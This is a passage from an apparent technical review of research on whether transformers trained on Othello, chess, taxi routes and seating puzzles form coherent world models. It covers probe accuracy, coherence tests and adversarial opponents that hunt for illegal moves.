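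Sharing a board between two games creates a problem when a list of moves is legal in both but leads to different positions. The best prediction then combines the legal moves of both games, weighted by how likely each game is. In the mixture with NoMidFlip, neurons in the fourth layer add a signal for the squares on which the two boards disagree, and an attention head in the fifth layer passes it on. Chawla and colleagues pushed this circuit towards one game or the other and measured how the network divided its probability among moves that were legal in only one of them. The moves legal only in Othello received a share of 0.48 without a push, 0.68 with a push towards Othello and 0.01 with a push towards NoMidFlip. Pushing another attention head in the same layer had no effect.

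The mixture with DelFlank works differently because few long move lists are legal in both games. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal Othello after ten moves. Longer lists that fit both games are therefore almost certainly from Othello, and the network treats them as Othello from its early layers. On these lists, the fifth-layer probe for the Othello board is about 99% accurate. The probe for the DelFlank board is only about 67% accurate, although it does very well on ordinary DelFlank games. Pushing the second layer towards DelFlank raises the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77.4%.

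These results show that the network can use the same board representation for games with different rules. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network selects between games, but not how it computes each position, so the results do not show that a single procedure computes the board. The DelFlank result also shows that the board's accuracy can depend on the training data. The network can track DelFlank positions, but it does so poorly for move histories that almost never came from DelFlank in training.

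### From local rules to "no world model"

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell compares a board built from local rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by adding more and more corrections. She contrasts this with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that makes questions about the planets easy to answer. She expects a network that relies on such rules to be brittle in sufficiently new situations and hard to adapt, for example to a 10 × 10 board.

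The larger board is a poor test of the difference because Othello-GPT has no vocabulary for the extra squares. It could not play there even if it applied Othello's rules perfectly on the ordinary board. The number of rules is not decisive either. A reader of Lin and colleagues commented that a program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If those checks ran in parallel, as they do in a transformer, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate all of them.

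That defence works well for the neurons that recognise legal moves, because many of them match almost exactly the patterns that Othello's rules imply. It works less well for the neuron that handles the column below A4, because its rule ignores the colours of the discs, and no correct description of Othello would generate such a rule. If the network computes most of its board with rules like this, its accuracy depends on other rules correcting the errors, and they may not do so in positions that were rare in training.

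Testing the rules that Othello-GPT normally uses to compute its board requires unusual lists of moves. The successful edits to impossible boards do not test these rules, because each edit bypasses them by supplying the board directly.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's rare illegal moves may come from unusual cases that its rules handle badly, but they did not check. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) find in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Nanda and colleagues' probes also become less accurate towards the end. Approximate rules could explain both trends, because late positions depend on more flips and so give the rules more chances to fail. But late positions may also follow more unrecorded passes, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may not need a perfect board by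 then.

If the local rules are simply how the network computes a reliable board, two lists of moves that lead to the same position should give the same decoded board and the same legal moves, even if one list is very unusual. The remaining errors should also be scattered. A probe with 99.6% accuracy per square and independent errors would get the whole board right in

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

of positions. If the rules tend to fail together, more boards than this should be perfect, and the others should have several errors each. Errors along a single line would prove little, because one missed capture mislabels every disc in it. Errors on unrelated lines would be more telling.

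The two views also make different predictions about games designed to mislead the rules. A researcher could construct games in which players repeatedly capture discs along the edges but leave the full columns beneath them unchanged, so that many rules like the one for A4 misfire. If the later layers reliably correct these errors, the network should play these games about as well as random games of the same length. If the corrections depend on patterns common in training, it should make many more illegal moves.

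## Defining coherence by which continuations a model accepts

If Othello-GPT's local rules together represent the board reliably, the network should allow the same moves after any two histories that lead to the same position. Checking this does not require probing the network's activations. Vafa and colleagues instead compare the sequences a model can generate with those the world permits.

### Worlds as finite automata

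The theory treats the world as a finite automaton, with a finite set of states, a finite list of moves, a starting state and a rule for where each move leads from each state. An illegal move leads to a reject state that no later move can leave, so it makes the whole sequence invalid. In Othello, a state is a board position together with the player to move. In the taxi data, a state is the current intersection together with the destination, because a ride may end only at its destination. The map has 4,580 intersections, which gives 4,580² such pairs. Adding one state for finished rides brings the total to about 21 million states.

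Let W(q) be the set of all sequences of one or more moves that are valid from state q. Let M(s) be the set of all sequences that a model can generate after history s, which means that it gives every move in them a positive probability. The model recovers the automaton if

M(s) = W(q)

for every state q and every valid history s that leads to q. A model can fail by generating an invalid sequence or by leaving out a valid one. The model from the earlier counter example, which always reverses its last step, does not recover the track, because it can never take two steps in the same direction.

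Vafa and colleagues prove that recovery is equivalent to exact next-move prediction, which requires a model to give positive probability to every legal move, and to nothing else, after every valid history. Recovery implies exact next-move prediction because a single move is a sequence of length one. Conversely, a sequence is valid exactly when each move is legal given the moves before it, and the model can generate it exactly when each move has positive probability given the moves before it. Exact next-move prediction makes these conditions agree at every step, so the model can generate all valid sequences and no others.

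The equivalence holds only for perfect prediction. A model can come very close to perfect without any information about the state of the world, so the equivalence does not justify the usual test, which counts how often a model's top-ranked move is legal.

### A guesser that is almost always legal

Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and any column that still has room is a legal move. The game continues until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so the state is just the number of discs in each column. A model could give each column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far.

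If each column has room for 1,000 discs, it can hold any number from 0 to 1,000. There are therefore 1,001⁷ boards, of which 1,000⁷ have no full column. On a share of

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

of all boards, every guess is legal. Most guesses are legal on the other boards too, so if every board counts equally, only about one guess in a thousand is illegal. The guesser's 99.9% would beat the 99.8% of Karvonen's larger chess network, although chess has far more illegal moves to avoid.

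The guesser is consistent with the proposition because its predictions are not exact. It gives positive probability to an illegal move whenever a column is full, but boards with a full column are so rare that they hardly affect the average.

Trained networks may use a milder version of this shortcut. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out the legal next moves. On new tasks, such a network tends to group together different boards with the same legal moves.

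### Continuations that separate two states

A test must check more than one move ahead to expose the guesser. Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which has one free space on one board and two on the other, and all the other columns have plenty of room. Playing the first column once is valid on both boards, but playing it twice in a row is valid only on the board with two spaces. The other 48 of the 49 possible pairs of moves are valid on both boards.

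The Myhill–Nerode theorem (1957) shows why such a continuation must exist. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is either valid after both or invalid after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of valid sequences exactly when the histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group, so for any two of its states, at least one continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other, although that continuation may be long.

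Vafa and colleagues define the interior of a pair of states as the set of continuations valid from both. The boundary from q₁ to q₂ is the set of continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂ and that stay in the interior until their last move. The boundary from the two-space board to the one-space board includes (1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (5, 1, 1). It does not include (1, 1, 4), because (1, 1) is already invalid on the one-space board. The boundary in the opposite direction is empty, because every sequence valid on the one-space board is also valid on the two-space board.

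Interiors can be very large. If every column on both boards has room for at least 20 more discs, all 7²⁰ (about 8 × 10¹⁶) sequences of 20 moves are valid on both, so a test limited to sequences of at most 20 moves cannot tell the boards apart.

### Boundary recall and precision

Boundary recall measures how much of the true boundary a model reproduces. For histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to states q₁ and q₂,

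recall = (boundary sequences the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂) / (all boundary sequences)

The guesser accepts every sequence of columns after every history, so it never accepts a sequence after one history and rejects it after another. The numerator is therefore zero, which makes the guesser's recall zero for the two boards above and for any other pair with a boundary between them.

Boundary precision starts from the model's own boundary, which contains the shortest sequences that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂:

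precision = (sequences on the model's boundary that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂) / (all sequences on the model's boundary)

Suppose a better model starts with the right count for both boards but fails to count a disc in the first column if the next disc goes elsewhere. Limited to sequences of up to three moves, the true boundary has 13 members: 1, 1; six sequences of the form x, 1, 1; and six of the form 1, x, 1, where x is any other column. The model gets 1, 1 and the x, 1, 1 sequences right, but it accepts 1, x, 1 on both boards because it no longer counts the first disc. Its recall is therefore 7/13, or 0.54. Its precision is 1, since all seven sequences in its boundary are in the true one. If it also wrongly rejected the single sequence 2, 2 on the one-space board, its precision would fall to 7/8.

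### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa and colleagues build two tests from these measures. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so recall is undefined and any sequence on the model's boundary is an error. Precision is therefore 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and reports both precision and recall.

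A model needs to pass both the compression test and the distinction test. The guesser gets a perfect compression score because it treats all histories alike, but it fails the distinction test. A model that stored every list of moves as a separate state could pass the distinction test but fail the compression test.

Neither test can examine every continuation, so both rely on sampling. For the taxi compression test, Vafa and colleagues choose a random intersection and destination. They walk backwards through the map at random to find two different routes of equal length that end at that intersection. After the first route, they sample 30 continuations from the model, using only moves with a probability above 0.01. They then replace the first route with the second and check whether every move in those continuations still has a probability above 0.01. If any move falls below the threshold, the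 pair fails. According to Beckmann and colleagues, a continuation runs until the model ends the ride or the whole sequence reaches 128 tokens, and the token that ends the ride must also be above the threshold.

The compression test measures only whether a model is consistent, not whether the continuations it accepts are legal. If a model accepted the same non-existent street after both routes, the pair would pass.

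For Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulate 1,000 random games and choose boards that at least two games reached by different moves. Random games rarely share a board after the first few moves, so the histories in this test are nearly all openings. Later positions appear only in the continuations.

In the taxi version of the distinction test, they draw 1,000 random pairs of states. They approximate the true boundary by checking continuations of up to five moves, and report that longer ones give similar results. They again approximate the model's boundary from 30 sampled continuations.

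Random pairs make this test fairly easy. Beckmann and colleagues find 104 different sets of legal next moves among Manhattan's intersections, so many random pairs probably differ in their legal next moves. A model is more likely to confuse two states with the same legal next moves, and random sampling gives such pairs no extra weight.

### How strict the compression test is

A pair passes only if all 30 continuations do. If each one passes independently with probability p, the pair passes with probability p³⁰, and

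0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

A model could therefore match on 97.7% of its continuations and still fail half the pairs. If each continuation had 50 moves, that would be one mismatch in about 2,150 moves.

A score of 0.50 is also compatible with more frequent mismatches, because they may be concentrated in certain pairs. If half of the pairs always matched and the other half never did, the score would still be 0.50, but only 50% of continuations would pass. The average pass rate could be anywhere between 50% and 97.7%.

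Changing the number of continuations gives some idea of which case applies. For the taxi model trained on shortest routes, Vafa and colleagues found a score of 0.14 with 10 continuations, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. If every continuation had the same independent chance of passing, the score would have fallen from 0.14 to 0.14³, or about 0.003, with 30. The model's low score must therefore come mostly from pairs that fail often. Vafa and colleagues report this check only for that model, so it does not settle the question for the model trained on random walks, which passes the test for about half of states.

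The length of the continuations also matters. The random-walk model scores 100% when the continuations are one move long. Beckmann and colleagues fixed 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination, to vary how far the model had to go. The score fell from 0.983 for destinations one to four moves away to 0.167 for destinations 61 to 99 moves away, even though both routes in a pair still decoded to the correct intersection in 99.8% of all cases.

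The failures with distant destinations still count as incoherence under the definition, because the model accepts different continuations from the same state. But they do not show that the model represented the two routes as ending at different intersections. The mismatch can arise at any of the dozens of moves that follow, and a single pass-or-fail result doesn't show which one.

### Choosing a threshold

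Neural networks of this kind give every possible move some positive probability. If the definition were taken literally, they could generate any sequence of moves, so the tests need to count a move as rejected when its probability is below a threshold ε.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue for such cutoffs by treating a language model's output as the true distribution mixed with a limited amount of smoothing. A word that the true distribution excludes can then receive only a small probability, so the true distribution must allow any word above a low cutoff. It may also allow words below the cutoff, especially where many words could come next. They therefore recommend removing a word only if its probability is both below the cutoff and low relative to the alternatives.

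A taxi has at most eight directions to choose from, so splitting the probability among its legal moves rarely makes each one very unlikely. A legal turn can still have a very low probability if it leads away from the destination. A pair also fails if a turn's probability is just above the threshold after one route and just below it after the other, such as 0.011 and 0.009, even though the model treats the two routes almost identically.

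Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests with other thresholds. The results below are for the random-walk model and come from a smaller sample than their main results.

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a threshold of one in a million, the model accepts almost everything and scores much like the Connect-4 guesser. None of the thresholds gives it a perfect score on all three measures, which supports the conclusion that it has not recovered the map. But the size of the failure depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.0001, the model separates different states almost perfectly and fails the compression test for about a fifth of states, compared with about half at 0.01.

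They also tried accepting a fixed number of top-ranked moves, or the smallest set of moves whose total probability reaches a given threshold, and again no model recovered the map. A fixed number is a poor rule, though, because even a perfect model would accept illegal moves at intersections with fewer exits than that number.

Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc. They instead test soundness, which requires only that the move a model chooses be legal, so it needs no threshold.

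### Whether exact recovery is a fair standard

Finite automata can describe board games, street maps and simple logic puzzles, but not worlds that need unlimited memory. Suppose a closing bracket is valid only if an earlier bracket is still open. Four closing brackets in a row can then follow a history with four open brackets, but not one with three. Each number of open brackets therefore forms its own group of equivalent histories. This gives infinitely many groups, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem no finite automaton can describe the rule.

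Vafa and colleagues call this restriction their main limitation and suspect that the core ideas extend to richer worlds. The idea of equivalent histories does make sense for the bracket rule. In practice, though, the researcher must already know which histories are equivalent, and nobody knows this for most of what language models are trained on.

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that a model cannot learn to match the world exactly from samples. They rely on a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold about learners that see only valid sequences. The learner knows a collection of possible languages, receives examples from one of them and must eventually settle on the right one. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) explains that no algorithm can do this in general, even for languages that finite automata produce. This is because a sequence missing from the examples may be invalid or may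 not have come up yet. Generating valid sequences is easier. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who also worked on the compression and distinction tests, prove in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that for any countable list of candidate languages, some learner will eventually produce only new and valid sequences.

Gold's theorem does not rule out exact recovery in principle for the models in these tests, however. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that Gold also proved a positive result for collections in which every language is finite. Othello games have at most 60 moves and the taxi data contain only rides of fewer than 100, so both languages are finite. A learner could always guess that the valid sequences are the ones it has seen, and it would be right once it had seen them all. This strategy is impractical because no training set could contain every possible game.

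The choice of training data is a better reason to question the standard. In data made only of shortest routes, a taxi never takes a legal turn that lengthens its trip. A model that predicts such data well should give those turns almost no probability, but the standard requires the model to accept them to count as having recovered the map. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess, where training on good games does not teach a model to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. A model can therefore score low because its map is wrong, or because it has a good map but gives some legal routes very little probability.

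Human games cause a further problem for the compression test. Karvonen's chess network estimates the players' strength from their earlier moves. Two histories that lead to the same position can suggest players of different strength, so an ideal predictor would give the next moves different probabilities after each history. The probability of a given move could then be above the threshold after one history and below it after the other.

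Random walks avoid most of these problems. Every legal turn occurs in the training data, and a random walk's next turn does not depend on how the taxi reached its current intersection. If two routes to the same intersection have the same destination and number of moves, an ideal predictor would give the same probabilities after both. The compression test holds the destination and number of moves fixed, so preferences in the training data cannot explain a failure by a model trained on random walks.

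## What the coherence tests found for taxi routes, Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the compression and distinction tests to transformers they trained on taxi routes, to the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues, and to language models solving seating puzzles. Most models did badly, but one of the Othello networks did almost perfectly.

### Three kinds of taxi route

From records of New York taxi rides in early 2014, Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points and matched them to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They then built three sets of training routes:

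- The shortest-path set has 2.9 million routes, each the shortest way from a pickup to its drop-off.
- The noisy shortest-path set has 31 million routes. To imitate traffic, they lengthened every street by a random amount and recalculated the shortest routes, using 50 such maps.
- The random-walk set has 91 million routes and ignores the taxi records. Each route starts at a random intersection and takes random legal turns, and the place where it stops becomes its destination.

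Each sequence gives the origin, the destination, the turns as compass directions and an end marker. The shortest-path model has 12 layers and 89.3 million parameters, and the other two have 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. On trips whose origin and destination had not appeared together in training, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the shortest route on 97% of trips.

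| Model | Legal next turn | Intersection probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained models look excellent in the first two columns. The coherence tests distinguish the random-walk model from the other two, and none of the three passes every test.

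A preference for short routes can also lower the distinction scores. Suppose two taxis are at intersections with a street going north, but only one needs to go that way. A perfect planner accepts N only for that taxi, and the test counts this as an error.

However, route preferences do not fully explain the low scores. If the shortest-path model gave legal detours a low probability and illegal turns a much lower one, a lower threshold would separate them. But lowering the threshold from 0.01 to one in a million raised the model's distinction recall only from 0.18 to 0.29. Little in the training would lead the model to rank legal detours above illegal turns, since neither appears on the shortest route to a given destination. The data as a whole still contain information about which streets exist, because a legal detour for one destination is part of the shortest route to another.

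The compression scores of the two shortest-path models are hard to compare with their probe scores. The compression test uses histories from random walks, which were rare in these models' training data, while the probe scores appear to come from ordinary held-out routes. The models may fail to track the taxi's position on unfamiliar routes, in which case a probe might fail there too.

This problem is much smaller for the random-walk model, because its training routes wander in the same way. A probe finds the taxi's intersection 99% of the time, and the model separates different states almost perfectly. Yet for half of the states in the compression test, the model accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after another route to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from this test, including 94 that failed, and decoded the correct shared intersection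 from both routes in every pair. The random-walk model is therefore the best evidence that a state can be decoded from a model whose behaviour is incoherent.

The compression score of 0.50 is less certain than its standard error of 0.02 suggests. The first version of *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, from June 2024, gave the random-walk model 0.68. Beckmann and colleagues later measured 0.52. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a new model on the same routes for six passes instead of one and got 0.65. They used more passes because performance had not levelled off after one, so some of the original incoherence may come from too little training.

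### Rebuilding the map

To draw the street map implied by a model's routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 pairs of origin and destination and generated a route for each. They kept only pairs that a route of fewer than 100 moves could connect. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections in their real places and no streets. It follows each route from its origin and handles every turn as follows:

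1. If the new map already has a street in that direction, follow it.
2. If it does not, and the intersection already has the maximum number of exits, abandon the route.
3. If the real Manhattan has a street in that direction, add it to the map and follow it.
4. Otherwise, consider a false street to each intersection within half a mile, and add the one that lets the route continue for the most turns.

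The algorithm also counts a route as a failure if it does not end at its destination. These rules favor the model, because the algorithm uses real streets where it can and otherwise chooses the false street that best fits the rest of the route.

They also help produce the strangest streets, because the algorithm ignores which way a false street runs. Suppose a route turns west at an intersection with no exit to the west. If the next turns fit best from an intersection two blocks east, the algorithm draws a street labelled W that runs east. A single street with an impossible direction is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned.

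The map made from the random-walk model's routes has many such streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain them, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and changed the label of one random turn in 20% of them, to match the share of the model's routes that were invalid. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did.

This control makes it unlikely that the model follows the taxi correctly and only occasionally outputs the wrong direction. After such a slip, the remaining turns still work from the real next intersection, so one short false street is enough to repair the route. But the control does not rule out a model that has a correct map but misidentifies its position. The remaining turns would then fit a different part of the city, and the algorithm might draw long streets between unconnected places. Beckmann and colleagues defend an explanation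 of this kind.

The sampled trips were also unusual. For the random-walk model, Beckmann and colleagues report a median distance of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with nine in training. The share of valid routes fell from over 95% on ordinary trips to about 75% on the sampled trips for the shortest-path model, 65% for the noisy model and 80% for the random-walk model. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the experiment, the random-walk model reached its destination on 81% of trips and made an illegal turn on only 8.5%, so more than half of its failures involved no illegal turn.

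Unusual trips do not fully explain the false streets. Vafa and colleagues also drew maps from 50,000 routes per model, with origins and destinations sampled as in training. More than 95% of these routes were valid, but the maps were still incoherent. Loosening the limits of the map-drawing algorithm did not remove the false streets either. With at most four exits per intersection and false streets of up to half a mile, the algorithm failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 random-walk routes. Allowing eight exits and a full mile reduced this to 1,323.

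### Detours

An incoherent model might still be useful if it could recover from a wrong turn. In the detour test, the model chooses its top-ranked turn at each step, but with a fixed probability the researchers replace it with another legal turn. A random detour is any legal turn, while an adversarial detour is the legal turn the model ranks lowest. After any detour, the taxi can still reach its destination within the length limit. The table shows the share of valid routes.

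| Model and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths, adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
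| Random walks, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The standard errors are as high as 0.05, so small differences mean little. But the fall from 0.99 to below 0.70 with only 1% detours is striking. Routes in the shortest-path data average about 38 moves, and the chance that such a route contains no detour is

0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68

The model completed 69% of trips with random detours and 66% with adversarial ones, about what one would expect if almost any detour caused the trip to fail. A person with a street map would plan a new route from the new position.

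The random-walk model is far more robust to detours. Vafa and colleagues note that it also does better on the compression and distinction tests, and they take this agreement as support for those tests. But the training data offer a simpler explanation for the ranking. Random walks contain many turns away from the destination, so a detour produces a history much like those the random-walk model was trained on, while one wrong turn gives the shortest-path model a history unlike any in its training data.

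Even the random-walk model failed on about half of the trips with 75% adversarial detours. Some of these failures may again have involved no illegal turn. In a similar test by Beckmann and colleagues, the model completed 63% of trips and made an illegal turn on 26%, so at least 11% failed for another reason.

### Two Othello networks with opposite results

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the championship and synthetic Othello networks. The detour scores are shares of valid games.

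| Test | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 50% random detours | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50% adversarial detours | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The synthetic network passes nearly every test. It still completes 97% of its games legally when the legal moves it ranks lowest replace half of its choices. The championship network fails the compression test every time and rarely finishes a game legally when detours replace 10% of its moves.

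The network's compression score of zero probably exaggerates its incoherence, because legal moves that strong players avoid can fall on either side of the probability threshold. The detour test has no threshold, so it is better evidence that the network has not learned the rules reliably.

Vafa and colleagues say that the existing tests rated the two networks similarly, but this overstates their case. The error rates from the first Othello study, 5.17% and 0.01%, look similar only if one counts legal moves instead, at about 95% and almost 100%. If errors were independent, a network that was wrong 5.17% of the time would complete a 60-move game legally with a probability of only

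0.9483⁶⁰ ≈ 0.04

The championship network nonetheless completed every game when there were no detours. Choosing the top-ranked move from the same start always produces the same game, so that perfect score may reflect very few different games. Unlike the older figures, the detour test shows how quickly the network fails when play departs from human habits.

### Random and purposeful training data

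In both Manhattan and Othello, the models trained on random sequences were the most coherent. One likely reason is that random walks include turns no sensible driver would take, so they provide more information about which turns are legal. Another is that the origin and destination determine a shortest route, so a model can in principle learn to predict it without tracking the taxi's position.

The Othello comparison is weak evidence for this, because the synthetic network was trained on about 180 times as many games, and Yuan and Søgaard's results show that the number of games matters.

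The taxi data allow a better comparison. The noisy shortest-path model and the random-walk model are the same size, and the noisy one trained on more tokens. It made five passes over 1.7 billion tokens, or about 8.4 billion in total, while the random-walk model made one pass over 4.7 billion. Yet the noisy model scored 0.05 on compression and the random-walk model scored 0.50. But the random-walk data contained three times as many different routes, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of randomness.

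Training on random data is not enough to make a model coherent, since the random-walk taxi model is still much less coherent than the synthetic Othello network. The random-walk model also imitates the wandering routes in its data, so although it is the most coherent of the three taxi models, it is a poor choice for anyone who wants a direct route.

### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to eight language models. Three people, A, B and C, sit in three seats in a row, and each statement gives information about who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far. For example, "C is in seat 2" and "A is two seats away from B" both leave the same two arrangements, with C in the middle. A coherent model should therefore judge any further statement the same way after either one. In both cases, it should judge that A could be in seat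 1 and that B could not be in seat 2.

The researchers could not see the probabilities of individual tokens, so they asked each model whether a further statement was valid and let it reason in words before answering. In the compression test, they asked about five statements after each of two sets of clues with the same meaning, and any difference in the answers counted as a failure. They also tested whether the models could solve a puzzle when the clues determined every seat.

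| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

In the paper's table, the larger Qwen model has a compression precision of 53%, so it was consistent more often than not. The other seven models score 35% or less, so low precision is still the general pattern. The table contradicts the text of the paper, which says that no model scores above 40%, and an appendix, which puts the limit at 35%.

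GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. If its five answers were independent, this would mean it answered consistently on about 73% of statements, since 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21. Some of the inconsistency could come from the word "valid" in the question. After "C is in seat 2", the statement "A is in seat 1" is possible but does not follow. A model that sometimes read "valid" as "possible" and sometimes as "follows from the clues" would contradict itself even if it had worked out the arrangements correctly.

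These results are from 2024, and newer models have replaced all eight tested. The scores show that a language model could solve such puzzles without treating equivalent clues alike, but they are not evidence of how current models would do.

### The incoherence objection

The taxi results are the main basis for the incoherence objection to probe evidence, which runs as follows:

- A model with a world model must support the same continuations after any two histories that end in the same state.
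- Some models do not do this, although probes can decode the state from their activations.
- A decodable state therefore does not show that a model has a world model.

The requirement of identical continuations comes from the definition of recovering a finite automaton, not from an experiment. The detour results give a practical reason to care about it, because a model that handles only familiar histories can fail when something unexpected happens. But one can reject the requirement as a definition of a world model. A driver who has an accurate map but misjudges their own position will give different directions at the same intersection on different days, and most people would still say the driver has a map.

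The compression scores are the most direct evidence that the models violate the requirement. The impossible streets and failed detours are further evidence of unreliable behaviour, but they do not compare two histories that end in the same state. The random-walk taxi model matters most for the objection because its state can be decoded on the same routes where it fails the compression test. The shortest-path models are weaker examples because their probe scores may not hold for the random histories in that test. The seating puzzles show that language models are also inconsistent, but Vafa and colleagues did not probe those models, so the results do not show whether a state could be decoded from them.

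Even someone who rejects the requirement has to accept the weaker conclusion that a probe accuracy of 99% does not guarantee that a model will behave consistently in the same state. Probe scores may still help to compare similar models. The random-walk model has both the highest probe accuracy and the highest compression score of the three taxi models, and the same is true of the synthetic network in Othello. Five models are too few to establish how closely the two scores are related.

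The synthetic Othello network is a counterexample to the blanket version of the objection, that models trained to predict sequences do not acquire coherent world models at all. The headline of MIT's news article about the research, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world*, is similarly general. The network was trained only to predict the next move, yet probes can decode its board, edits to that board change its moves as expected, and it passes the compression, distinction and detour tests almost perfectly.

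A defender of the blanket version could reply that the definition requires exact recovery, so a compression score of 0.98 is still a failure. By that standard, one illegal move in a million games would also disqualify a network. The championship and synthetic networks would both fail, and the objection would not account for the large difference between their results on the coherence tests.

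## Adversarial chess games and learning new tasks from few examples

The results of the coherence tests depend on a probability threshold. Two other behavioural tests need no threshold. In the first, an opponent plays legal chess moves chosen to make a network reply with an illegal one. In the second, researchers train a network on a small new task and check which histories it then treats alike.

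### A standard that is easier to meet

Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if

m(s) ∈ L(s)

for every valid history s after which at least one move is legal. Here m(s) is the move the model chooses and L(s) is the set of legal moves. Recovering the automaton requires a model to accept every legal move, while a sound model may ignore most of them. A chess network that never considers bad moves can therefore be sound.

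Balogh and Jelasity also prefer soundness because, by the theorems described earlier, a learner can reach it but cannot achieve exact recovery in general. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof uses an abstract learner with an endless supply of examples, so it gives no reason to expect soundness from a transformer trained on 10 million games.

Soundness does not imply a world model either. The counter model that always reverses its last step is sound, even though it ignores its position. Such shortcuts are much harder to find in chess, where the opponent chooses every other move. The test is to search for an illegal reply, since a single one disproves soundness.

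### Opponents that look for an illegal reply

Three of the six training sets contain random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which Stockfish plays White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

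Half of the 24 networks learned to predict the next move in the usual way. For the other half, the target was an equal probability for every square with a movable piece, followed by an equal probability for every square that the chosen piece could reach. These targets covered every legal move in each position, not just the one played. Within each half, some networks also learned to output the board state.

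Each network played Black and always chose its top-ranked move. It played 1,000 games against each opponent, starting from ten-move openings in its training data. Apart from the attack on the board probe described earlier, the opponents were:

- a random opponent, which plays any legal move;
- a friendly opponent, which plays the legal move that the network itself ranks highest;
- a detour opponent, which plays the legal move that the network ranks lowest;
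- a look-ahead opponent, which tries every legal move and plays the one after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

The look-ahead opponent beat the 12 networks trained on random games in 97.2% to 100% of games. The detour opponent, taken from the tests by Vafa and colleagues, did about as well as random play. The table covers the six networks with ordinary next-move training. Its last column shows results for a variant of the look-ahead opponent that maximises the total probability of all illegal replies.

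| Training games | Legal moves in test games (%) | Random opponent succeeds (%) | Friendly opponent succeeds (%) | Look-ahead variant succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34 | 95.4 | 41.9 | 100.0 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14 | 85.4 | 40.8 | 99.9 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86 | 67.3 | 17.2 | 99.4 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.40 | 82.3 | 51.3 | 100.0 |
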